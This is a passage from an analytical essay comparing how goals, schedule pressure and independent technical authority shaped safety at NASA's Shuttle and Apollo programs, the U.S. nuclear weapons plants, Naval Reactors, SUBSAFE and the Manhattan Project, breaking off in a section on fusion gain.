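NASA kept launching the Shuttle despite formal warnings about the O-rings in its boosters. From December 1982, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA rated the O-rings "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and that a failure could destroy the vehicle. In January 1985, a Shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights, and hot gas got past the first ring and reached the second. That July, after engineers found erosion on a second ring from another flight, NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived the constraint for each flight that followed. The month before Challenger launched, officials closed the problem in the tracking system, although engineers were still working on a permanent fix. The commission concluded in *An Accident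 Rooted in History* that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joint was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA's Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers had evidence that cold made the seals worse but too little data to quantify the effect. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which a senior vice president told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after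 liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

The commission concluded that NASA had made a contractor prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that launching was safe. No safety engineer heard the argument, and the commission reported in *The Silent Safety Program* that nobody had thought to invite one.

### One in 100 and one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, lists estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

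The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not settle the disagreement, because a vehicle with the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100 would complete 24 flights safely about 79 percent of the time. Managers treated the record as evidence for their own figure. Feynman cited a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 24. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that a vehicle with a crew necessarily had a chance of success close to 1.

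Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated their number to keep their funding, or may have believed it because they had lost touch with their own engineers. Either way, NASA needed a figure like theirs to promise routine flight. It could not have sold satellite launches, or invited a schoolteacher aboard Challenger, on a vehicle that would probably kill its crew within about a hundred flights. The Shuttle was eventually lost twice in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been roughly one in a million.

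Feynman also described how a launch schedule changes technical standards. When engineers can't meet the original criteria in time, someone alters the criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that flights can still go ahead.

### Falling foam

NASA redesigned the booster joints and waited 32 months before flying again. It stopped launching commercial satellites and moved management of the Shuttle to Washington. The commission had also asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but limited it to policy, advice and coordination. Safety staff at the space centers still got most of their money from the programs they were checking.

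The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the Shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power during the 1990s. From 1994, the White House required NASA to cover any overruns on the International Space Station from the human spaceflight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large program. The Shuttle workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. NASA handed much of the safety work to a contractor and cut mandatory inspections by more than half. In 1999, an outside team warned that managers were using past success to justify accepting more risk, much as earlier managers had done with the O-rings.

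The warning applied to the insulating foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed any debris, but debris hit the Shuttle on every flight, and technicians got used to replacing damaged tiles between missions. NASA classified foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within its experience, or as an accepted risk. The largest pieces came from a ramp of foam near the struts that held the Shuttle to the tank. Investigators eventually counted seven losses from this ramp, the last on Columbia's final flight.

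On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing. It was about 400 times larger than anything the engineers' damage model could reliably handle. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, and managers declined. They asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images, though only the images could have shown whether there was one. Two weeks later, Columbia broke up during reentry, killing all seven crew members.

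The board noted that this, too, reversed the burden of proof. Unlike in 1986, safety representatives attended the meetings, where they listened and agreed.

### A date without a reason

The board listed the "lack of an agreed national vision for human space flight" among the organizational causes of the accident. The full list, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the record of a congressional hearing, also includes early design compromises, tight budgets and schedule pressure. The board thus blamed both the lack of a goal and too much emphasis on meeting a date.

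NASA planned a Shuttle launch for February 19, 2004, to carry Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the space station. In 2001, a task force had recommended limiting NASA to four Shuttle flights to the station per year to save money, and when managers rearranged the flights, the Node 2 launch fell on that day. Managers thought the date was realistic and assumed they could move it if they had to. But the station was late and over budget, and NASA was effectively on probation with the White House and Congress, so meeting the date became the way to prove that the agency could manage its work.

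By the late summer of 2002, technical problems had delayed several flights, and NASA needed to launch ten missions in under 16 months to meet its target date of February 19, 2004. "Days of margin" became a main measure for judging both the Shuttle and the station, and it typically filled more than half the slides in managers' monthly briefings to NASA's administrator. Headquarters sent out a screen saver that counted down to the launch. Technicians worked through holidays, and managers skipped or deferred some tests they had previously called requirements. By December 2002, the managers' own charts showed a most probable launch date between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but the official target had not changed.

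The date probably affected how NASA handled the foam. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the same ramp came off a Shuttle and hit one of its boosters. This was the first known foam loss from the ramp that managers did not classify as an anomaly. They assigned someone to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked about the foam mostly because of how it might affect the next launch. The board concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" these decisions.

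However, the Node 2 date can't explain why people had come to see falling foam as normal. Five of the seven known foam losses from the ramp had happened by 1994, and NASA had called one of them an accepted risk in 1992, nine years before anyone scheduled Node 2.

The missing goal better explains that longer history. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) argues that since the 1970s, nobody had given NASA a mission important enough to justify spending on Apollo's scale. To get money, NASA had to satisfy many different supporters, and it usually got less than its plans required. This left NASA trying "to do too much with too little". The most direct link to safety is that politicians and NASA's leaders put off upgrades that would have made the Shuttle safer because they could not agree how long it would keep flying.

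The lack of a vision lasted thirty years, through 111 safe Shuttle flights as well as two fatal ones, so it is too general to explain why a particular crew died. A government could also leave the goal open and still pay for enough inspectors. The board called the lack of a vision a policy decision in itself, because leaders had repeatedly declined chances to agree on ambitious goals. It made no formal recommendation because it thought the content of the debate over goals went beyond its mandate.

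The two causes are connected, and the connection seems to me the most useful lesson of Columbia for mission specification. 

NASA had no agreed purpose by which Congress could judge it, so it had to prove itself by launching Node 2 on schedule. The date became important for reasons nobody could explain. One employee said it "just seemed like an arbitrary date", and another wondered whether missing it would mean the end of NASA. Apollo's managers knew what they would lose by landing in 1970, but in 2002 nobody could say what NASA would lose if Node 2 were a month late, so nobody could judge how much risk was worth taking to avoid the delay.

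Of the two, the date probably did more of the immediate harm. The board still called deadlines an important management tool. It asked NASA for a flight schedule that matched the available resources and for regular checks on the risk that each deadline added.

### Plants that counted plutonium

The factories that made American nuclear weapons had a simpler measure of success than the Shuttle. The wartime bomb project built the first of them to produce a few bombs. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took them over and added more, and private contractors ran them. Presidents approved the size of the stockpile, and officials calculated how much plutonium and other material it required. The approved size kept rising, and the stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

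At Hanford, in Washington State, workers made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel in reactors and dissolving it in acid. Dissolving the fuel released radioactive iodine, which settles on pasture, gets into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so the plant could protect its neighbors by waiting to dissolve the fuel. Fuel that sat for 80 days had only about a thousandth of its iodine left. But waiting delayed the plutonium, and in 1945 Hanford dissolved fuel after only weeks. Longer waits and filters cut the releases sharply over the next few years.

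Liquid waste was a slower problem. Hanford put its most dangerous waste in underground tanks, many with a single steel wall, and planned to find a permanent solution later. About a million gallons leaked into the ground. Rocky Flats, near Denver, where workers shaped plutonium into bomb cores, had serious fires in 1957 and 1969, and plutonium contaminated land outside the plant. None of this showed up in the output figures, and because the work was secret, the neighbors didn't know enough to complain.

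The Atomic Energy Commission set the production targets and decided whether its plants were safe. Civilian power reactors needed licenses from 1954, but the weapons plants did not. The Department of Energy inherited both the plants and this arrangement in 1977.

It broke down in the late 1980s. The department shut its last plutonium-producing reactors over safety concerns, and in June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats for evidence of environmental crimes. Three weeks later, Energy Secretary James Watkins publicly admitted that his department's underlying culture had treated adequate production and a safe, healthy environment as "not compatible objectives", and said he strongly disagreed. He announced that at least 51 percent of contractors' performance fees would depend on safety, health and environmental results. In the multitask model, this raised the reward for the neglected task, although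 inspectors still had to find a way to measure it.

The belief that Watkins described also turned out to be wrong about production itself. After decades of putting output first, Rocky Flats stopped making bomb cores in 1989 and never started again. Cleaning up the weapons plants has cost far more than $100 billion and will take decades longer.

### How the nuclear Navy says no

Watkins had been a submarine officer and worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program for more than three decades. The program, Naval Reactors, belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy and is responsible for every reactor on a Navy ship, from research and design to disposal. Like the Shuttle program, it exists to maintain an ability, and its work is never complete. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500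 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

SUBSAFE has the narrower job of keeping water out of submarines and making sure a crew can recover if some gets in. The Navy started it in 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The only submarine the Navy has lost since, Scorpion in 1968, had not been through SUBSAFE certification.

Both programs work by taking decisions about technical requirements away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. Suppose the manager of a submarine program is running late and wants to install a pipe fitting that doesn't meet a SUBSAFE requirement. The process works roughly like this:

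1. The requirement is already in writing, and the manager does not own it. An organization with final authority over technical requirements does.
2. The manager has to ask that organization for an exception. Running late is not a technical reason, and its engineers answer for the requirement, not for the delivery date.
3. The organization that verifies compliance must agree as well, so persuading one sympathetic engineer isn't enough.
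4. If both refuse, the manager has to fix the fitting. Verifiers who don't report to the manager check the work.
5. Without certification, the submarine can't operate normally. When SUBSAFE began, the Navy restricted the depth and maneuvers of each submarine until it had passed.

The restriction in the last step makes refusal easier, because the Navy can keep a submarine in shallower water when its safety is in doubt. NASA's managers could only launch a Shuttle or hold it on the ground, which made every objection harder to accept.

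Naval Reactors applies the same principle. Its headquarters records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to drop one has to answer the original argument. Contractors submit their recommendations in formal written reports after review by other experts. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees, management has to supply the criticism itself. The fleet operates the ships day to day within limits set by an independent division of Naval Reactors. The director serves for at least eight years, which is longer than most officials who might seek favors stay in office.

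Naval Reactors also studies other organizations' accidents. By 2003, it had trained more than 5,000 of its staff on the lessons of Challenger, while NASA had no comparable program for its own engineers.

### What the Columbia board borrowed

The board compared this with how NASA had organized the Shuttle. One program office controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one safety official held overlapping jobs for the center, the Shuttle program and headquarters, so he was partly responsible for checking his own work. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve each launch. NASA had not adopted the proposal when Columbia flew.

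The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the Shuttle. It would write the technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify independently that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, the managers who stopped calling the October 2002 foam loss an anomaly could not have done so.

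The board asked for more than a bigger safety office. In Naval Reactors, the engineers in charge of the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate staff that monitors their work. After Challenger, by contrast, NASA had set up a safety organization that was separate from its main engineering work but depended on the Shuttle program for money. Such a group doesn't know enough to win a technical argument with the program, and opposing the program could put its funding at risk.

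The board also considered the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets and sends the Air Force a formal letter when one is ready to launch. Rockets that went through this process failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how mature the rockets were.

Normal accident theory, which the board also used, holds that complicated organizations fail in ways nobody can foresee, and that each extra safeguard adds complication. The board therefore warned that additional protective layers are not always the best choice. It proposed moving existing decisions to different people, which adds less complexity than a new round of reviews, though some coordination problems were still likely.

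At the hearing in September 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House committee, was already worried that NASA was rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates and advertising changes to its safety organization that didn't address the board's findings.

### Authority, money or the goal

The four programs had the same kind of goal and very different records.

| Program | What people counted | Money | Who could refuse | Safety record |
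|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Flights, cost per flight, later days of margin | Fell by about 40 percent in real terms in the decade before Columbia | Managers who also controlled the schedule | Two crews lost in 135 flights |
| Weapons plants | Plutonium and warheads | Plentiful during the buildup of the 1950s | The agency that set the output targets | Widespread contamination |
| Naval Reactors | Ships able to go to sea | Relatively stable | Engineers outside the chain responsible for schedule | No reactor accident in 5,500 reactor-years |
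| SUBSAFE | Certified submarines | Relatively protected from budget pressure | Two organizations outside the submarine program | No certified submarine lost |

The closest comparison is between Naval Reactors and the weapons plants. Both ran reactors during the Cold War, largely in secret and with no end state, under the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy. Their goals took about the same form, so that form can't explain why the weapons plants contaminated their surroundings on a large scale while Naval Reactors avoided a reactor accident. The authority to refuse differed sharply. In the weapons plants, refusing meant producing less, and officials judged themselves by production.

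The evidence indicates that independent authority matters more to safety than stable funding. The weapons plants were already polluting when money was plentiful and they were expanding fastest. NASA's budget was about 16 percent higher in real terms in 1985 than in 1975, but Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Too little money still does damage, since the Shuttle's managers cut inspectors to save money. Stable funding also helps keep a safety group independent, because a group that depends on a program for its funds can lose them when it causes trouble.

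The two nuclear programs also differed in who bore the risk. Naval officers sleep a short distance from their reactors, and foreign governments can refuse to let a nuclear ship into port. Hanford's managers faced nothing similar, because the harm fell on farmers and their children, years later and mostly without their knowledge. It may be easier to give someone veto power when the people in charge would suffer from a bad decision. The Shuttle is an exception, since NASA's managers knew the crews personally and launched anyway.

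A program's goal may still affect safety by making it easier or harder to refuse permission to operate. An open-ended program should have an advantage over Apollo, because a month's delay should matter little without a final date. The Navy kept that advantage and could send another submarine if one failed an inspection. NASA gave it up when it promised 50 flights a year, and again when it tied the space station's reputation to one launch. If a program's supporters justify it by its rate of output, every refusal weakens their case, and an independent authority has to be strong enough to withstand that pressure every time.

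### Limits of the comparison

The absence of accidents up to 2003 is not enough to prove that the Navy's reactors are much safer than average. Even at the worldwide rate of about one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years, a program would have about a one-in-three chance of completing 5,500 reactor-years without one. Naval Reactors may well be much safer than that, and its methods give good reasons to think so.

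The board also chose the Navy programs because they had done well. A fair test would include organizations that failed despite a strong independent authority, and the board did not look for any. The Navy combined independent authority with protected budgets, long-serving leaders and a culture of open disagreement, and Rickover personally shaped much of it. A government that copied only the organization chart might get much less of the benefit. NASA now has technical authorities who must agree to exceptions, but in 2024 it still flew a crewed Starliner with a waiver whose justification its own safety panel couldn't find.

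The technologies differ too. Submarine designers can add weight for safety that a rocket could not lift. The Navy also had thousands of reactor-years of experience to learn from, while the Shuttles had spent a total of about three years in orbit by 2003.

A better test would keep a program's goal the same and change only who can refuse. The weapons plants nearly provided such a test when Congress created an independent board in 1988 to oversee their safety, although the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. But the Cold War ended soon afterward and the plants stopped making new material, so the pressure for output disappeared just as the oversight arrived. Congress has since set a target of at least 80 new plutonium cores a year, and pursuing it will show whether the oversight holds up when production matters again.

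## When the goal is reached or loses its reason

An open-ended program runs its risks for as long as it is funded. A goal that can be reached should limit those risks, because the program can end once it is met. Apollo ended, but only after six more crews had flown following the first landing. The Manhattan Project continued after many of its scientists had lost their reason for joining it.

### What stopping is worth

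If each flight has a risk p of loss, the chance of at least one loss in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, that chance would be about 10 percent for Apollo's 11 crewed flights and about 74 percent for the Shuttle's 135 flights. To keep the total risk at about 10 percent over 135 flights, engineers would have to cut the risk per flight to about 1 in 1,200. Stopping early can therefore reduce a program's total risk as much as making each flight twelve times safer.

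The risk of death for an Apollo crew may have been higher than 1 in 100. According to IPS News' *The Greatest Leap, part 5*, a 1965 assessment gave each crew about a 96 percent chance of surviving, well below NASA's 99.9 percent target. When Apollo 11 returned, NASA planned nine more flights to the Moon but flew only six.

| Risk of losing the crew, per flight | Six flights (Apollo 12 to 17) | Nine flights (Apollo 12 to 20) | 135 flights |
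|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 9% | 74% |
| 4 in 100 | 22% | 31% | 99.6% |

The formula assumes that the risk never changes. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 4 in 100 and engineers remove a tenth of what remains after every flight. Then the chance of ever losing a crew never rises above about one in three, however long the program lasts. An open-ended program can limit its total risk if it learns fast enough and doesn't take on harder missions.

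When a program reaches its goal, the benefit of another flight falls, while the risk in the formula stays the same. Another flight is worth making only if its benefit exceeds p × L, where p is the probability of losing the crew and L is the harm of that loss. Suppose the first landing is worth 100 points, the second 10, and each later one a point less than the one before, while losing a crew does 500 points of harm. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 needs a benefit above 5 points and would stop after six landings. Someone who puts it at 4 in 100 needs more than 20 points and would stop after one. These values are invented, but they show how two people can agree about the value of lunar science and still disagree about when to stop.

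Flying less before reaching the goal does not necessarily reduce total risk. NASA's official history, *Project Apollo*, records that George Mueller wanted Apollo 10 to land, arguing that fewer flights meant less risk. The crew and the managers in Houston replied that a rehearsal would make the landing itself safer, and Apollo 10's lunar module was too heavy to land anyway. Both sides wanted to reduce total risk, Mueller by flying fewer missions and Houston by lowering the risk per flight.

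### Apollo 13

The crew of Apollo 13, the second to fly after NASA met Kennedy's goal, nearly died. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* traces the trouble to a series of small events on the ground. At the main contractor's plant, workers jarred one of the spacecraft's oxygen tanks, which probably shifted a loosely fitted filling tube. In March 1970, after a practice countdown, technicians at the launch site couldn't empty the tank normally. They improvised an untested procedure that kept its heater running for about eight hours.

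The 28-volt thermostat switches then fused shut. The contractor had raised the specified voltage in 1965, but the tank's maker never changed the switches. Parts of the heater probably reached 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit and ruined the insulation on nearby wires. The temperature gauge read no higher than 85 degrees, and nobody checked the meters that would have shown the heater still drawing current. According to NASA's account, engineers were unaware of the damage and decided not to replace the tank, which would have meant a costly launch delay.

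Nearly 56 hours into Apollo 13's flight, a short circuit set fire to insulation in an oxygen tank, and the escaping oxygen crippled the spacecraft. The review board called the accident "nearly catastrophic" and blamed a combination of mistakes and a "somewhat deficient and unforgiving design". Chris Kraft, who had directed Apollo's flight operations, argued in 1989 that the hardware was fine and that people had mishandled it. The board has the better case, because nobody had ever tested whether the tank's heater switches would open under load. Engineers had also re-examined the oxygen system after the 1967 Apollo 1 fire and missed the danger.

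The board also stressed that the accident was not a chance malfunction in the statistical sense. Once that tank was aboard, a fire was close to certain eventually. The exposure formula is still useful, but p now stands for the chance that a given spacecraft carries a serious undetected fault. A manager deciding whether to fly again can't tell which spacecraft has such a fault, and each new flight is another chance of choosing one that does.

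### Why Apollo ended at 17

NASA canceled Apollo 20 on January 4, 1970, because it faced a tight budget and needed a Saturn V to launch Skylab, its first space station. The Apollo 13 accident happened three months later, so it can't have been the reason. On September 2, NASA canceled two more flights and renumbered the rest, so the program would end with Apollo 17.

Money was the stated reason for the September cuts as well. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history on the Apollo Explorer site, reports that Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, wanted to get the most from Apollo while keeping enough money for what came after it. Two panels of scientific advisers had urged him to fly all six remaining missions. The Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014) says that NASA itself chose the cuts, to free money for the Shuttle.

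Risk was also a concern. Roger Launius, a space historian quoted in Scientific American's *Down to Earth*, says that the Apollo cancellations were "not just about money", since NASA had already bought the rockets. Apollo 13 had made managers more worried, and public interest had fallen. In October 1970, George Low, NASA's acting administrator, had to say whether he would give up Skylab or another Moon landing. He preferred to keep Skylab, mainly for its scientific return, but he also mentioned that flying in Earth orbit was less risky than flying to the Moon.

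The clearest evidence of a safety motive concerns Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston center. *Project Apollo* lists him among a few people at NASA who wanted no more flights after the first landing. In *Robert R. Gilruth*, a memoir of his former boss, Kraft (2004) quotes him as saying, "We must stop. There are so many chances for us losing a crew." At a 1989 workshop, transcribed in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), Gilruth said that NASA had more spacecraft it could have flown, but that he hadn't wanted to fly them. He thought six landings had taught scientists most of what they would learn, so another wasn't worth the risk.

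Gilruth was speaking three years after the Challenger accident, which may have affected his memory. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, he had pressed headquarters in the spring of 1968 to move faster on equipment for longer and more useful stays on the Moon. The two positions are compatible if he thought that risking a crew should achieve something substantial. Gilruth didn't make the decision himself. Kraft says only that it had his tacit approval.

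President Nixon also feared an accident. Logsdon (2014), in *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration*, writes that Apollo 13 affected him deeply and that he tried hard in 1971 to cancel Apollo 16 and 17. The Planetary Society adds that he worried about how a disaster would affect his re-election in 1972. Caspar Weinberger, the deputy director of the White House budget office, talked him out of it, so the flights went ahead in the one decision where fear of a death was prominent. Weinberger (1971), in *Future of NASA*, wrote that officials were cutting NASA's budget "because it is cuttable" and that canceling the flights would suggest America's best years were over, but he didn't mention the danger to the crews.

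The budget therefore explains when NASA cut flights and how many it cut. Risk probably made some managers less sorry to lose them. Kennedy's goal had a less direct effect, which was to make it harder to ask for more. Mueller recalled that support in Congress and the White House faded once the president had decided the task was finished.

The money went to the Shuttle, a program with no such end. Low had argued in October 1970 that it would let NASA keep flying people "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, says that this argument won because it spared Nixon from choosing a goal. NASA gave up three flights to the Moon and later flew the Shuttle 135 times, losing the crew on two of those flights. Ending Apollo reduced the risk from that program, but it did not reduce the risk that NASA's astronauts faced over the next forty years.

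### A bomb without a German rival

Physicists who had fled Europe persuaded the American government to look into an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. The effort grew into the Manhattan Project, which General Leslie Groves ran from September 1942. Groves later testified that the secretary of war had told him to produce the bomb as early as possible in order to end the war. That instruction didn't name Germany, so the fear that drove many of the scientists was never part of their formal mission.

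The fear of a German bomb faded well before the American bomb was ready. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but people in the American project didn't accept this. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had done.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* gives two reasons. In March, Groves had remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of the year, it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, so Rotblat no longer had a purpose in being there. Security officers, who had a file wrongly accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets, told him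 not to discuss why he was leaving. His official reason was worry about his wife in Poland.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the story is more complicated than the usual version and became public only when Rotblat told it in 1985. Rotblat's account of his motives is therefore a forty-year-old memory. But his explanation of why others stayed isn't especially flattering to anybody. Many wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide.

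There is little sign that anyone in authority considered stopping the project. In May 1943, a committee overseeing it had already discussed Japanese ships as a first target, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan. CERN Courier notes that everyone knew Japan lacked the means to make a bomb, yet few at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to save time than after Germany surrendered.

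Groves still saw a reason to build the bomb, because the war had not ended. If the project's instructions had named the German bomb as the reason for building an American one, the papers from Strasbourg would at least have forced someone to decide whether to continue.

### What the project gave up for speed

The wartime safety record is mixed. The project kept the prewar limit for external radiation, a tenth of a roentgen a day, and in 1945 Los Alamos cut its limit for plutonium in a worker's body from five micrograms to one. DuPont, which built the reactors at Hanford, fitted the first one with 2,004 fuel tubes, although the physicists had asked for about 1,500. When the reactor stalled in September 1944 because a fission product was absorbing its neutrons, this margin saved time by letting engineers load enough fuel to overcome the absorption.

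People outside the project had less protection than its workers. Most of the radioactive iodine that Hanford ever released came out in 1945, because the site dissolved its fuel after only weeks of cooling. To learn how to measure plutonium in workers and so protect them better, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with it from April 1945 onward, nearly all of them without proper consent.

The first test explosion, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Groves wanted a result before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. The project's meteorologist objected to the date because he expected thunderstorms, and rain delayed the shot by an hour and a half. Fallout drifted northeast over ranches. Monitors later found a family the planners hadn't known about, living in a canyon about 20 miles away where some of the heaviest fallout had landed. The army evacuated nobody and told the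 press that an ammunition store had blown up. Five days later, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, advised Groves to hold any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles.

Some of this was justified. Many people were dying every week that the war with Japan continued, and an earlier bomb might have saved many of them. But that argument no longer applied after the war, when people kept working as though they still had to hurry. On August 21, 1945, a week after Japan agreed to surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto an assembly around a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin received a fatal dose from the same core when his screwdriver slipped while he was demonstrating a similar experiment.

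The bomb factories kept making plutonium after the Atomic Energy Commission took them over in January 1947, without anyone having to announce a new goal.

### Why programs outlive their reasons

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. The best-known experiment on it is Barry Staw's, from 1976. Business students played an executive who chose one of a company's two divisions to receive research money, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average. Those told that someone else had made the bad choice gave it about $9 million. Staw concluded that people spend more to show that they were right the first time.

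In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether money already spent makes people more willing to continue a project. They asked people to imagine running an airline company that had nearly finished developing a plane when a rival brought out a better one. About 85 percent said they would spend the last million dollars to finish it. When the question left out the earlier spending, only 17 percent said they would put a million dollars into the same plane.

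The bomb project shows signs of both. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who ran war production for Roosevelt, warned him that spending was approaching $2 billion and that a failure would bring relentless investigation. An official with that worry has a reason to want the bomb finished, whatever its purpose. But escalation can't be the whole explanation, because Truman had no part in starting the project and still continued it, and the war with Japan gave him a forward-looking reason to do so.

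Apollo's defenders sounded like Arkes and Blumer's subjects. After the 1970 cuts, the astronomer Thomas Gold compared NASA to someone who buys a Rolls-Royce and then won't pay for gas, and the chemist Harold Urey contrasted the $40 million saved with the $25 billion already spent. They were partly right. NASA had already paid for the rockets, so another landing would have been cheap, and that was a reasonable thing to consider. But the Rolls-Royce comparison leaves out the risk to the astronauts, which each new crew would face in full.

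Changing who decides can help. Staw and two colleagues later found that California banks were quicker to recognize and write off bad loans after senior managers left. Nixon, who hadn't started Apollo, was also more willing to end it than the people who had built it. But the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island suggests that a new decision-maker may not be enough. Its cost rose from about $75 million in the 1960s to more than $5 billion by 1989. Jerry Ross and Staw argued that the utility continued at first because the plant looked profitable, later because its backers had reputations to defend, and finally because the utility's survival depended on it. The utility gave up only when New York State agreed to a settlement that let it recover much of its loss from customers.

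These experiments used students and imaginary money, and none had participants weigh a life against money already spent. The Shoreham study examines a real project, but only one, chosen because it went wrong. Still, the pattern fits the end of Apollo, because NASA's leaders gave up the last flights in exchange for something else to build.

### Ending a program or renaming it

Apollo 12 through 17 were in some ways a new program under an old name. After the first landing, Kraft recalled, scientists decided what the missions would do. NASA never had to justify that change as it would have a new program, because it had ordered the rockets years earlier. The supply of Saturn Vs limited the number of flights. James Webb had begun to shut down production in 1968, and NASA suspended it indefinitely in January 1970, so continuing to fly to the Moon after the existing rockets ran out would have required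 paying to restart production.

The bomb factories had no such limit. Once they had met the wartime goal, they could go on making plutonium with the same people and equipment. Stopping them would have taken a separate decision, because the next budget was enough to keep them running. A terminal objective is more likely to end a program if continuing requires new approval from people who did not start the program and will not lose their jobs by refusing. Otherwise its managers can find another mission, as Ergas saw French agencies do.

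Writing down the reason along with the goal also helps. Engineers would build the same American bomb whether it was meant to deter a German one or to end the war, but the two purposes differ in what would justify stopping. If the instruction had given deterrence as the reason, Rotblat could have pointed to it, and security officers would have found it harder to treat his question as a private matter.

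Ending a program has drawbacks that the exposure formula leaves out. Scientific American quotes Harrison Schmitt, who flew on Apollo 17, saying that the greater mistake was to stop building the rockets and spacecraft. The teams had been improving with every flight, and Kraft feared he wouldn't know how to rebuild what held them together if NASA ever lost it. NASA has had to relearn much of that work for Artemis with new vehicles, with whatever risk a new system's first flights carry. Anyone who wants to end a program for safety's sake should therefore ask whether it is likely to start again. If it is, a few uncrewed or less ambitious flights may keep people in practice at less risk than a fifty-year gap.

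## Fusion: goals defined by a physical measurement

The goal of a fusion program is usually a ratio of two energies. This sounds more exact than Apollo's goal of landing on the Moon, but checking it takes a calculation, and someone has to decide which energies to count. Two large public programs have spent decades working toward such a ratio. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, reached its goal in 2022, ten years late. ITER, the seven-party reactor project in southern France, doesn't expect to start using its full-power fuel until 2039. Both have cost far more than planned, and neither has had a serious radiation accident.

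### Gain, ignition and the Lawson criteria

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive. The mixture needs temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius, at which it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion power a plasma produces divided by the heating power supplied from outside. ITER aims for a Q of 10, or 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

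Fast helium nuclei carry about a fifth of the energy from each reaction and keep it in the plasma, while neutrons carry the rest out. A plasma therefore supplies Q/(Q + 5) of its own heating, which is 17 percent at a Q of 1 and two-thirds at a Q of 10. At a Q of 10, ITER's plasma would add 100 megawatts to the 50 from outside. At ignition, self-heating covers all the losses, so operators could turn off the outside heating and Q would be infinite.

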